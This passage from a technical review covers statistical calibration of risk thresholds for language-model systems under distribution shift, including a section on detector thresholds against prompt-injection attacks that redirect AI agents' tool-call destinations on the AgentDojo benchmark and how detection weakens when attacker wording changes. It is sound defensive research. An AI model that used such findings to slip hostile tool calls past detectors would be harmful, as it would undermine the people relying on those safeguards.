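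The calibration set was also effectively small, because its 192 replies came from only 24 request wordings, six for each task. If a seventh wording for a task came from the same source as the first six, it would still have up to a 1-in-7 chance of producing a reply that scored above all the earlier ones for that task. The false-alarm rate could therefore average up to 14% even if the kind of request didn't change. Having too few wordings could explain the 7.8% rate for gpt-6-luna, but the 35.9% rate for gpt-6.1-sol is much harder to explain that way.

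The gap between the models probably comes from how faithfully they follow instructions. When asked to quote or reuse a text, gpt-6.1-sol reproduced it in full in 93 of 96 test replies, compared with 30 of 96 for gpt-6-luna. At the filter's default threshold, all of those complete copies set off an alarm, while ordinary acknowledgements set off none. A model that follows instructions better can therefore trigger more false alarms. Half of Xiao's requests asked for copying, so the false-alarm rates would be lower in a mailbox where few people ask for that.

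### New tools and new attacks

Rahman and colleagues give the best evidence that a threshold can still work after a change. They used recorded runs from six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. AgentDojo has four sets of tools, for banking, office work, Slack and travel. For each model, they tested on each set in turn after calibrating on the other three, which gave 24 tests. The test set had different tools and argument names from the calibration sets. The target was for an attacker's change to get through in at most 2% of the fields that specify where an action goes.

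They also froze thresholds and tested them under eight combinations of new attacks and new models, with 725 to 1,346 fields in each. Both experiments averaged over 20 random seeds:

| Threshold | New tools: tests within 2% | New attacks and models: share within 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One for all fields, conformal | 12 of 24 | 57.5% |
| One for all fields, fixed | 14 of 24 | 65.6% |
| One per kind of field, fixed | 19 of 24 | 100% |
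| One per kind of field, conformal | 24 of 24 | 100% |

The "fixed" thresholds omit the conformal correction. The conformal thresholds had a worst violation rate of 1.5% on new tools and zero on new attacks and new models.

The change only partly explains the failures in the first two rows, because a single threshold never guaranteed a 2% limit for destination fields. With GPT-4o, a single threshold with a 10% overall budget let attacks through in 10.5% of destination fields even under the original conditions.

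The separate thresholds held partly because they were strict. In the paper's main comparison, they altered or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. If the agent abandoned every flagged call, it completed 9.9% of its tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence. These task figures are estimates, because the team applied the thresholds to recorded runs and did not let the agents try again after a block. Recalibrating the conformal thresholds on the new attacks and models lowered the share of tests within 2% from 100% to 97.5%, which suggests that the frozen thresholds were stricter than necessary.

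The team also tested a different change, removing the attacker's exact wording from the untrusted text the agent had read. The detector compares each field with that text, so its ability to rank attacked fields above harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. With a single threshold fixed on the original attacks, violations then averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Separate conformal thresholds for each kind of field, recalibrated on the new attacks, kept violations to 0.04% but altered or blocked 84% of harmless fields. Because only the separate thresholds were recalibrated, the comparison doesn't show whether they would have kept violations low without new labels.

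### What predicted the damage

The size of a change did not reliably predict how much control was lost. Replacing 17% of the science questions pushed Qwen over its target in almost half of the trials. By contrast, when Rahman and colleagues gradually added noise to their detector's scores, a fixed threshold for destination fields stayed within 2% until the total variation distance reached about 0.41. Replacing an entire set of tools caused a smaller loss of control than asking one model to reason before answering.

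The margin left by calibration was a better predictor of whether a threshold would hold. Qwen's threshold on the science questions had an average margin of 3 percentage points, and a moderate change in the prompts was enough to use it up. The separate thresholds for tool calls let through at most 0.3% of attacks under the original conditions, against a target of 2%, and they held when conditions changed. An operator who expects the mix of prompts to change can create a margin by calibrating to a stricter target than the real limit, but the model will then answer fewer prompts.

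The loss of control also depended on whether the score still separated good outputs from bad ones. Where the new prompts were harder and the scores reflected this, the system mostly answered fewer of them. The largest losses came where the score no longer separated good outputs from bad, as with the reasoning template and after the attackers' wording was removed. A falling answer rate is not a sign of safety, since the reasoning template cut the answer rate by 19.5 percentage points while the risk nearly tripled.

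The exact numbers should not be applied to other systems, because the template result comes from one 4-billion-parameter model, one benchmark and three templates. In a multiple-choice test the score comes directly from the probabilities of a few options, whereas scores for free-text answers often come from sampling several responses, and a new template may affect those differently. Stronger models have lower base risks, so fewer would fail a 10% target as Kotte's did. But their operators will often want stricter targets, and the same problem then recurs at a lower error rate. Xiao's results show that a filter whose score depends on wording is still at risk with newer models.

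None of the four studies used logged traffic from a live service, so they can't show how often ordinary changes make a threshold fail. An operator can get a more relevant figure by repeating the tool experiment with their own labelled prompts. They would leave out one customer, month or product at a time, calibrate on the rest, and measure the risk on the part they left out.

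## Correcting for a difference with unlabelled deployment prompts

Labelling new prompts takes time and money, but the prompts are available as soon as users send them. An operator who sees the mix of prompts changing can use these unlabelled prompts to reweight the old labelled ones and choose a threshold for the new mix. This works only under conditions that the operator cannot fully check with unlabelled prompts, and it needs far more data than ordinary calibration.

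### Reweighting the calibration prompts

Write p(x) and q(x) again for the shares of prompt x in calibration and deployment, and ℓ(x) for its expected loss at the threshold in use. Then

deployment risk = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the calibration population, with each loss multiplied by the likelihood-ratio weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common a prompt is in deployment than in calibration. The operator can therefore estimate the new joint risk by averaging the weighted losses over the labelled prompts.

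The formula is valid only if the expected loss on any given prompt is the same in calibration and deployment, as in any covariate shift. Every deployment prompt must also have had some chance of appearing in calibration, since otherwise p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined.

In the running example, 1,000 calibration prompts came from the 90/10 mix and traffic has moved to 50/50. Each routine prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each unusual prompt a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. At the threshold of 0.80:

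| Group | Prompts | Answers | Wrong | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 810 | 16 | 0.56 | 450 | 8.9 |
| Unusual | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 250 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 26 | | 700 | 58.9 |

The weighted selective risk is 58.9/700, or 8.4%, which matches the true figure for the new mix. The weighted joint risk is 5.9%. The operator has learned, without any new labels, that the threshold no longer meets its 5% target.

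The estimate is less precise than 1,000 prompts would suggest, because a few heavily weighted prompts dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/(900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. That figure is too high, because the formula assumes that losses vary equally across prompts, and in this example ten wrong answers to unusual prompts make up 85% of the weighted errors. The standard error of the selective risk is about 2.1 percentage points, which the operator could also get by labelling roughly 240 fresh prompts from the new mix.

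### Tightening the threshold

The operator now repeats the earlier scan with weights. Suppose the answers at the stricter thresholds split between the groups as follows:

| Threshold | Routine: answers (wrong) | Unusual: answers (wrong) | Answer rate on new mix | Weighted joint risk | Weighted selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 392 (7) | 8 (1) | 26% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.90 | 625 (13) | 25 (5) | 47% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
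| 0.80 | 810 (16) | 50 (10) | 70% | 5.9% | 8.4% |

For joint risk, conformal risk control carries over with weights in place of counts. The imaginary worst-case prompt receives the weight of the new prompt, w_new, so a threshold passes if

(weighted errors + w_new)/(Σ wᵢ + w_new) ≤ α.

For an unusual new prompt, w_new is 5. The threshold of 0.90 passes at (32.2 + 5)/1,005 = 3.7%, and 0.80 fails at 6.4%. If the weights are exact, the original rule's average guarantee holds on the new mix.

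Selective risk is harder to control. Only the threshold 0.95 has a weighted estimate below 5%, and one more error among its eight unusual answers would raise that estimate to 5.4%. The binomial test does not apply to weighted errors. The operator can instead multiply each prompt's earlier selective-risk score (1 − α for a wrong answer, −α for a right one and 0 for an abstention) by the prompt's weight, and test whether the expected value is zero or less. At 0.95 the sample average is −0.004, but with δ = 5% the empirical Bernstein bound would require an average of −0.057 or lower, because a single value can be as high as 4.75. If all the proportions stayed the same, the threshold would need about 29,000 labelled prompts to pass.

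The threshold has to be stricter both because the new mix of prompts is riskier and because the weighted evidence is weaker. With 1,000 prompts, none of the three thresholds can be certified for selective risk.

### Estimating the weights

The example assumes that the operator knows the groups and their shares. Free text usually has no such groups, so the operator has to estimate a weight for each prompt. The standard method has four steps.

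1. Convert every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts.
3. Convert the classifier's probabilities into weights, and limit the extreme ones.
4. Check that the weighted calibration prompts resemble the deployment prompts.

If the classifier gives a prompt the probability c of coming from deployment, its weight is

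w = c/(1 − c) × (number of calibration prompts)/(number of deployment prompts).

Suppose the operator pools the 1,000 calibration prompts with 10,000 unlabelled ones from the new mix. The pool contains 5,100 unusual prompts, 5,000 of them from deployment, so a perfect classifier gives an unusual prompt c ≈ 0.98. The odds are 50 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/10,000 gives the correct weight of 5. If the classifier outputs 0.99 instead, an error of about one percentage point, the weight nearly doubles to 9.9.

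An embedding can discard a feature that affects the loss. If it places easy and hard tax questions side by side and the share of hard ones rises in deployment, the weights will not reflect the change. The expected loss at that point in the embedding rises, so the first condition fails for the embedding even though it still holds for the full text of each prompt.

An embedding can also keep too much information. Suppose it has 384 independent, normally distributed features, and each feature's average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation. Each change is small, but their effects multiply across features. Even with perfectly known weights, the effective sample size of 1,000 prompts falls to about 1,000 × e^(−384 × 0.01), or 21. Real embedding features are correlated, which can make this drop smaller or larger depending on how the averages move. With exact weights, adding features never raises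 the effective sample size.

An operator can often get better results by basing the weights on a short list of features, such as topic, language, length and the system's own score, so that the weights only have to correct for differences in those features. This requires prompts with the same features to have the same expected loss in both populations. That is a stronger assumption than the original one, and testing it requires some labels.

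**Classification.** A flexible classifier can memorise which prompts belong to the calibration set. It then gives nearly all of them a probability close to zero of coming from deployment, so their weights are too small and their relative sizes are mostly noise. The operator can avoid this by computing weights only for prompts that were not used to train the classifier. The classifier may also rely on an irrelevant difference, such as a date format that changed between the two periods. The resulting uneven weights waste labels without correcting any risk.

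Capping large weights, known as clipping, makes the estimate less variable but biases it. If the operator caps the weight of 5 at 3, the effective sample size rises from 360 to about 540, but the estimated selective risk falls from 8.4% to 6.5%. The capped estimate understates the risk here because the prompts that became more common are also the ones on which the system makes the most mistakes.

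**Balance.** *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (Choi, 2026) turns the last step into a formal test. Before looking at the new prompts, the operator fixes the weights, a list of features and a tolerance for each feature. The test then compares each feature's weighted average in calibration with its average in deployment. A small observed gap could be luck, so the whole confidence interval for the deployment average must lie within the tolerance of every plausible value of the weighted calibration average.

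If the feature in the running example is the share of unusual prompts, its weighted calibration average is 50%, but the calibration set has so few unusual prompts that the 95% interval runs from 44.8% to 55.2%. No deployment share is within 5 percentage points of both ends, so the operator cannot confirm balance to that tolerance however many new prompts arrive. As Choi points out, this happens because the calibration data are too uncertain, and it is not evidence that the weights are bad. With a tolerance of 10 points, the deployment interval has to fit between 45.2% and 54.8%, and the interval from 10,000 prompts drawn from a 50/50 mix would easily do so.

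Choi uses intervals that stay valid while the operator keeps checking, so the operator can stop as soon as every feature passes. The result covers only the chosen features. It also cannot show that the expected loss has stayed the same, because it uses no labels from deployment.

**Unseen prompts.** The weighted estimate leaves out any kind of prompt that is missing from the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the new traffic is the 50/50 mix and 10% is an unseen kind of prompt. If the system answers half of the unseen kind and gets half of those answers wrong, the true selective risk is 11.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 8.4%.

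The average weight of the calibration prompts should be close to 1, and a departure from 1 is a warning sign. Here the average would be 0.9, because the calibration prompts represent only 90% of deployment. Many methods rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the problem, so the operator should check the average before rescaling. A safer response is to have the live system abstain on prompts that the classifier flags as unlike any calibration prompt. The guarantee then covers only the remaining prompts, and the operator has to recompute the weights for them.

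### Tests on language models

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this correction for language models. The method chooses among system prompts instead of thresholds, but the statistical problem is the same. It trains a classifier to estimate the weights and puts an interval around each weight to allow for error. It then uses rejection sampling, which keeps each labelled prompt with probability w/b, where w is the prompt's weight and b is at least as large as the biggest weight. The prompts that are kept form an unweighted sample from approximately the new population, so standard tests apply after a further allowance for error in the weights.

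Rejection sampling is simple, but on average it keeps only n/b prompts, which is 200 out of 1,000 in the running example. At a threshold of 0.95, the system answers about 52 of those. A 5% target at δ = 5% requires at least 59 answers, even if none has an error.

Zollo and colleagues had far more data. They used 40,000 scored conversations from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 38,961 unscored prompts that red-teamers had written to provoke harmful replies. About a tenth of the data went to training the classifier. The aim was an upper bound on the median toxicity of replies to the red-team prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

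| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound from the original data, without correction | 0.00078 |
| Bound with correction | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The corrected bound held, but the uncorrected bound failed by only 0.00005, so this is weak evidence that the correction was necessary. The corrected bound is about 19 times the measured value, which is tolerable for a median close to zero but would be far too loose for an operator whose true risk is 3% and whose target is 5%.

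*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of embedding-based weights. Its method returns a set of possible answers and controls how often the set omits the correct one, so its results do not carry over directly to selective risk. The method follows the steps above but changes the new prompt's weight. In high dimensions, that weight can be so large that the imaginary failure outweighs all the real data, and the set then has to include every answer. Lin and colleagues replace it with the largest weight among the calibration prompts, which also gives one threshold for a whole batch of prompts.

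The replacement still makes the method cautious when a few calibration prompts carry most of the weight. If one prompt has a weight of 150 and the others total 850, the imaginary failure has a share of 150/1,150, or 13%. This exceeds a 10% limit on failures, so the method would return every answer.

The experiments covered 16 open-weight models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen models, on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. For each model, calibration used one subject and testing used another, which gave 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The target coverage was 90%, meaning that the answer sets should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and reduced the number of severe failures, but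 it made the sets modestly larger. Three embedding models and three types of classifier gave similar results.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the weights. Two school subjects overlap little, so a good classifier would separate them easily and leave few calibration prompts with useful weights. The large imaginary failure then makes the sets bigger even if the weights contain no information. The biggest improvements came on the pairs where ordinary calibration did worst, which suggests that the method did more than enlarge all the sets uniformly, but the classifier's ability to separate subjects could also produce that pattern. A comparison with ordinary calibration at a stricter target, chosen to give sets of the same size, would settle the question.

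As with the bound from Barber and colleagues, the guarantee falls short of 90% by an amount the operator cannot measure without labels. Lin and colleagues show that the shortfall is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions and the heavily weighted prompts are close to the new ones.

### Requiring a minimum answer rate

A corrected threshold may meet its risk target only because the system answers very few prompts, as with 0.95 in the running example. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers operators who also need the system to answer at least a share β of deployment prompts. Its procedure either certifies that a threshold meets both requirements with probability 1 − δ or certifies no threshold.

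The risk test uses labelled calibration prompts because labels are needed to tell whether answers are wrong. Whether the system answers depends only on the score, so the operator can test the answer rate on unlabelled deployment prompts without weights. If the true answer rate at a threshold is 30%, about 230 unlabelled prompts give an even chance of showing at δ = 5% that the rate exceeds 25%. If the true rate is 26%, about 5,200 prompts are needed for the same chance.

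Liu and colleagues prove that both requirements grow quickly near the limit of what is possible. Let s be the slack, the gap between the required answer rate and the highest rate at which any threshold could meet the risk target. Let κ measure how far the error rate of the answers near that limit exceeds α. Up to constants and logarithms, the procedure needs

labelled prompts ≈ β/(κs)² and unlabelled prompts ≈ β/s².

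Halving the slack therefore quadruples both. Under this scheme, more labelled prompts cannot make up for a shortage of unlabelled ones unless the operator knows the weights exactly and can estimate the new answer rate from the calibration prompts.

These rates apply when the weights are known. If the operator knows only that no weight exceeds some limit, Liu and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can reliably certify, however many prompts it has, even with plenty of slack. Unlabelled prompts are therefore useful only with an assumption about the form of the weights. The paper assumes that the operator can divide prompts into K groups in advance, with one weight per group, as in the running example. If the weights vary within a group along with the expected loss, the certificate can be wrong, and the procedure cannot detect this.

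They audited the procedure on synthetic data in 1,024 combinations of settings, which they call cells, with at least 1,000 repetitions in each:

| Method | Cells in which it certified | Cells with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with allowance for their error | 8 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, treated as exact | 1,024 | 662 |

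Neither of the first two methods issued a false certificate. But the practical version, which estimates the weights, was almost unable to certify because it has to allow for error in them. In one setting, the version with known weights always certified with 16,384 samples, while the practical version needed 1,048,576, which is 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other details, so estimating the weights accounts for only part of that increase.

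Using more groups makes the problem worse. With about a million samples, the practical version certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8 and never with 16. An operator should therefore use the fewest groups that capture the change.

The audit also supports looking at the weights of answered prompts instead of those of all prompts. In one family of 640 synthetic cases, the number of labelled prompts needed had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the overall effective sample size and 0.94 with a similar measure restricted to answered prompts. A second family gave a weaker correlation of 0.50 for the restricted measure, so the exact strength is uncertain. The overall measure is less relevant because it also includes prompts the system doesn't answer. In the running example, if the system answered no unusual prompts, all its answers would have the same weight and count in full, but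 the overall effective sample size would still be 360.

Liu and colleagues also tested the procedure on real questions. They calibrated on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about encyclopedia passages, and used NewsQA, a similar set about news articles, as the deployment data. They required a selective risk of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The procedure refused in all 1,000 resamples for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

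The refusals were justified. The team later used the NewsQA labels to estimate that, at a risk of 10%, Llama could answer only 5% of prompts and DeepSeek 21%, so no amount of data would have helped. Treating the estimated weights as exact led to a certified threshold for Llama in 99.9% of resamples, with a true selective risk of about 28%. The result shows that the procedure can avoid a serious mistake on real text, but not that it can certify a good threshold when one exists, since neither model had one.

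### Alternatives to weighting

If the live system can identify each prompt's group, the operator can certify a separate threshold for each group without knowing the groups' new shares. Overall selective risk is an average of the groups' selective risks, so if every group meets the target, any mix of them does too.

In the running example, routine prompts keep their threshold of 0.80, with 16 errors in 810 answers. No threshold in the table can be certified for unusual prompts, so the system abstains on all of them. On the 50/50 mix, it answers 45% of prompts with a selective risk of about 2%. With a single threshold of 0.95, it would answer only 26%, and the data are insufficient to certify that threshold. But with separate thresholds, users with unusual prompts get no answers until the operator labels enough of those prompts to certify a stricter threshold.

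*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each group to remove false claims from long answers. Several models estimate the probability that each claim is true. The filter keeps claims in order, from most to least probable, as long as the product of their probabilities stays above the group's threshold. If three claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, the successive products are 0.99, 0.94 and 0.75, so a threshold of 0.90 keeps the first two claims.

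Within each group, such as a type of medical question, the chance that every remaining claim is true is at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration samples. The guarantee still holds if the groups' shares change, but not if the questions within a group change. Noh and colleagues note that small groups get more cautious thresholds and so lose more true claims.

A worst-case bound requires neither groups nor weights. The operator states how far the new population may be from the old one and chooses a threshold that is safe for every population within that distance. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) derives such bounds for systems that retrieve examples before answering. The bounds cover any loss between 0 and 1, including non-monotone losses, and the paper reports that they held on four text datasets when the test data changed.

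The cost is easy to calculate for the Hellinger distance, H, a standard measure that runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. It is defined by H² = 1 − Σ √(p(x)q(x)). If the old joint risk is r, the new one can be as high as

sin²(arcsin √r + arccos(1 − H²)),

as long as the angle in brackets is at most 90°. The 90/10 and 50/50 mixes are 0.32 apart, so a joint risk of 2.6% could become 34%, compared with the true 5.9%. To guarantee 5% at every population within a distance of 0.1, the operator would have to get the old risk down to 0.7%. At a distance of 0.2 the formula allows 7.8% even if the old risk was zero. Worst-case bounds are therefore practical only for small changes or lenient targets, and the operator still has to justify the stated distance.

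Fresh labels from deployment need the fewest assumptions. They cover new kinds of prompt and changes in the right answers, and they work with the ordinary tests. In the running example, 240 fresh labels would estimate selective risk at 0.80 as precisely as all 1,000 weighted prompts. Weighting makes more sense when the operator already has many thousands of labelled prompts, the change is moderate, and a few recognisable groups account for it.

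Even then, a small fresh sample is worth labelling as a check. If the weights are right, the model should answer about 168 of 240 new prompts at a threshold of 0.80 and make about 14 errors. If people find 30 errors, the expected loss has probably changed or the weights don't correct for some difference, and the operator should stop relying on the old labels.

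## Watching the threshold in use and recalibrating

A check on 240 fresh prompts describes only the week in which the operator drew them. Traffic keeps changing, so the operator has to keep checking for as long as the threshold is in use. Some checks take very little work because they need only prompts and scores, but measuring the risk requires labels.

### Signals that need no labels

An operator can watch the prompts' embeddings, the distribution of scores and the answer rate without labelling anything, and these signals react quickly. If the system in the running example receives 10,000 prompts a day, its daily answer rate varies by chance by only about 0.35 percentage points around 86%, so a fall to 84% would be noticeable within a day. People would have to label several hundred answers to notice that selective risk had risen from 3% to 5%.

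The trouble is that each signal can move while the risk stays put, or stay put while the risk moves.

Opoku and Banahene measured how far each prompt's embedding lay from those of the recent prompts before it, and checked whether violations (risk scores above the limit set for the prompt) were more common among the most distant tenth. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, violations were 2.4 percentage points more common among those prompts. When GPT-2 continued prompts from a toxicity dataset, they were 4.4 points less common. The average distance also hardly changed when the stream switched to prompts of a different toxicity level (1.354 before and 1.362 after), although the violation rate was 12.1% over the next 25 prompts and 9.0% over the 125 after that. The MMLU result met a success criterion that Opoku and Banahene had set in advance, but they decline to call the distance an alarm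 because the effect reversed on the toxicity dataset.

Risk can rise while scores stay the same. Suppose the insurer raises the excess on its policies from £250 to £350, but the claims manual that its assistant reads still gives the old figure. Customers ask the same questions and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, so the embeddings, scores and answer rate don't change. But if 5% of answers quote the excess, selective risk rises from 3.0% to about 7.9%.

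The answer rate can also fall harmlessly. If a new welcome screen adds 1,000 greetings to every 10,000 prompts and the system abstains on all of them, the answer rate drops from 86% to 78% and selective risk stays at 3.0%.

These signals are therefore best used to decide when to label more answers. They are also useful for detecting changes to the system itself. An operator can run the same few hundred stored prompts every day and compare the scores. Traffic can't affect those scores, so a shift larger than the usual sampling noise means someone has changed the model, the template or the software around them.

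### A random audit with repeated looks

The operator can check the risk directly by labelling a random sample of the answers the system gives. The operator will want to look at the results often, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If the true risk is exactly at the target and the operator runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on fresh answers every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

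The betting test from the section on sample sizes solves this when the bets go the other way. To raise an alarm, the tester bets against the claim that the risk is at most α, so after each labelled answer

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + κ(loss − α)],

where the operator chooses the bet κ, between 0 and 1/α, before seeing the label. If the risk is at most α, the bets break even or lose on average, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of ever reaching 1/δ to at most δ, however often the operator looks.

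Kotte proves a version of this for systems that see outcomes only for the prompts they answer. The wealth doesn't change when the system abstains, so the test can run without the missing label. The proof assumes that every answered prompt has an expected loss of at most α given its text and score. That is too strong for the running example, where one in five answers to unusual prompts is wrong. A random audit allows a weaker assumption. If each audited answer is drawn at random from the current answers, its expected loss before the draw is the current selective risk, and the proof holds as long as that risk is at most α.

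Suppose the operator audits 100 answers a week with α = 5%, δ = 5% and κ = 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.95 and each right one by 0.95, and the alarm sounds at 20. The mix of prompts has just moved to 50/50, so the true selective risk is 8.4%:

| Week | Answers audited so far | Wrong so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 200 | 17 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 300 | 26 | 27 |

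The alarm sounds during the third week. Based on average growth, it takes about 330 audited answers to sound at a true risk of 8.4%, and about 32 at 20%.

The example makes the test look faster than it would usually be, because it starts the test on the day of the change. While the risk is low, the bets lose. After 1,000 audited answers with 30 errors, wealth is below one trillionth, and if the risk then rose to 8.4%, the alarm would take about 3,600 more answers to go off. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth into twelve stakes, start betting with a new one each month, and sound the alarm when the total reaches 20. The guarantee still holds, because the total also breaks even or loses on average when the risk is acceptable. A stake that starts just after the change has to grow 240-fold to reach 20, which takes about 600 answers at a risk of 8.4% and about 60 at 20%.

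An alarm is evidence that the risk went above α at some point during the audit. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the risk stayed at or below α, since the risk may be only slightly too high or the audit too small. The sample also has to be random. Complaints and thumbs-down clicks over-represent errors that users can recognise, and the customer who received the old excess figure probably can't tell it was wrong. If some labels take longer than others, the operator should place the bets in the order the cases were drawn, so that difficult cases aren't repeatedly postponed.

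### Moving the threshold after each outcome

Adaptive methods change the threshold continually in response to outcomes. Most build on adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. Opoku and Banahene study a version in which the limit for each response is a high quantile of past risk scores. When this limit is above a cut-off, the system abstains or asks for review.

The quantile depends on an allowed level, aₜ, which starts at α. After each outcome,

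aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − vₜ),

where vₜ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.02, a violation lowers the level by 0.018, which makes the next limit more cautious. Any other outcome raises the level by 0.002. The two movements balance when one response in ten is a violation.

Adding up the updates over T prompts gives

violation rate − α = (a₁ − aₜ₌ₜ₊₁)/(γT), with the final level taken after the last of the T prompts.

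The level cannot go far. Below 0, the limit becomes infinite, so there can be no violation and the level has to rise. Above 1, every response counts as a violation and the level has to fall. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the violation rate is within

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ)/(γT)

of α. With the numbers above this is 46/T, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 prompts and 0.46 after 10,000. Nothing in the argument depends on where the prompts come from, so the bound holds even if users react to the threshold.

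It gives little information about any particular stretch of traffic. Over a window of K prompts, the excess violation rate equals the fall in the level divided by γK, and the level can fall a long way after a period with few violations. If easy traffic causes no violations for 200 prompts, the level climbs from 0.10 to 0.50. About 28 responses in a row can then break their limits before the level drops below zero.

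The bound also doesn't limit the violation rate within subgroups. A group that sends 5% of prompts could suffer a violation every time, and the overall rate would still be about 10% if the rate for everyone else was about 5.3%. Late labels delay adjustments to the level. If labels take a week and 10,000 prompts arrive each day, the system handles 70,000 prompts before it can use the first outcome to change the level.

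The update also needs an outcome for every prompt, but a live service usually gets feedback only on the answers it gives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for that case. The system picks a threshold at random for each prompt, favouring those with low past losses. The loss is 0 for a right answer, nearly 1 for a wrong one, and slightly more than α for an abstention.

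One user reaction can be used to update many thresholds. If the system shows an answer with a score of 0.85, it would have shown the same answer at any threshold up to 0.85, so the method updates all of those. If the system abstains, the method updates only the stricter thresholds, at which the system would also have abstained. To compensate for the outcomes it misses, the method divides each loss by roughly the probability of observing it.

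Lee and colleagues prove that the expected number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share grows no faster than the square root of the number of prompts. The excess selective risk therefore shrinks over time if the system keeps answering a steady share of prompts, but it can be sizeable early on. With 10,000 prompts and 8,600 answers, one term of the bound allows 86 extra errors, or 1 percentage point, and the bound allows further errors for learning which thresholds work. Lee and colleagues report that the method controlled selective risk on question answering with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, including when the questions shifted or an adversary chose them.

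### Do similarity weights help?

PromptShift-CRC, the rule that Opoku and Banahene set out to test in June 2026, combines the online update with weights on past prompts. It gives more weight to prompts that resemble the current one, and relies more on the most recent prompts when the current one looks unfamiliar. The weights don't affect the long-run bound, so any benefit must appear in the short run, just after a change.

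The team ran five artificial streams 30 times each. They also built streams from real outputs: a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,565 MMLU questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions, and GPT-2 on 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with a classifier scoring each continuation. They arranged the prompts in blocks, by subject or by the toxicity of the prompt, so the moment of each change was known. The target was a 10% violation rate:

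| Method | Artificial streams, all prompts | Artificial streams, 150 prompts after a change | Toxicity streams, 150 prompts after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 66.6% | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Recent prompts only, no online update | 14.6% | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| Short recent window with online update | 9.9% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.9% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC without online update | 12.1% | 21.4% | 11.2% |

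Every online method reached the long-run target, and nearly all of the improvement came from the update rather than the weights. Because a method can cut violations by setting higher limits, the team compared PromptShift-CRC with plain windows of recent prompts at the same average limit. The difference after a change was at most 0.55 percentage points in every setting and did not always favour the same method. DtACI, an existing method that runs many step sizes at once and favours those that work best, did as well or better in most settings.

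This is partly because embeddings group prompts by topic, which is a weak guide to risk. The weights were also nearly uniform on real text. For a prompt from the most toxic group, the similarity weight on other prompts in that group was only 1.03 times the weight on prompts outside it. Making the weights four times sharper concentrated them, but only two of 146 comparisons on real data met the team's criterion for a gain, and they would have expected about three by chance.

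PromptShift-CRC has a modest practical use because an operator can't know beforehand which window will work best. The shortest window was best on the artificial streams, and the longest was best on the toxicity streams. The weighted rule always beat the worst window but seldom beat the best one.

The MMLU runs show that a system can meet its target for the long-run violation rate while letting the model answer almost no prompts. The model's risk scores were so often close to 1 that the limit was too, and the system met the 10% target while intervening on at least 99.9% of prompts. The experiments used small models and revealed every outcome immediately, so a live service with slow or missing labels would probably do worse.

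### A reversed update

On the 16 dataset transfers described earlier, Kotte's adaptive threshold missed the 10% target as often as the fixed one, 14 times, at each of seven step sizes. That looks like a strong result against adaptive methods until one reads the update:

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − loss),

where an abstention counts as a loss of zero. The system answers when the score is at least λ, so a higher λ is stricter. After a wrong answer the bracket is negative and λ falls, which loosens the rule at the moment it should tighten. The pseudocode in the appendix has the same update and the same answering rule, and the main text describes the movement in the same direction, so this is unlikely to be a misprint in one formula.

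The results also look like those of a reversed rule. In 8 of the 16 transfers, the system answered at least 90% of prompts, with an average loss between 0.43 and 0.73. A correct update would have withheld answers until joint risk was near 10%, which at a 50% error rate means answering about one prompt in five. As the step size grew from smallest to largest, the number of transfers with joint risk above 10% rose from 9 to 12, and the average share of prompts withheld fell from 59% to 26%. Under a correct update, larger steps should bring joint risk towards the target faster.

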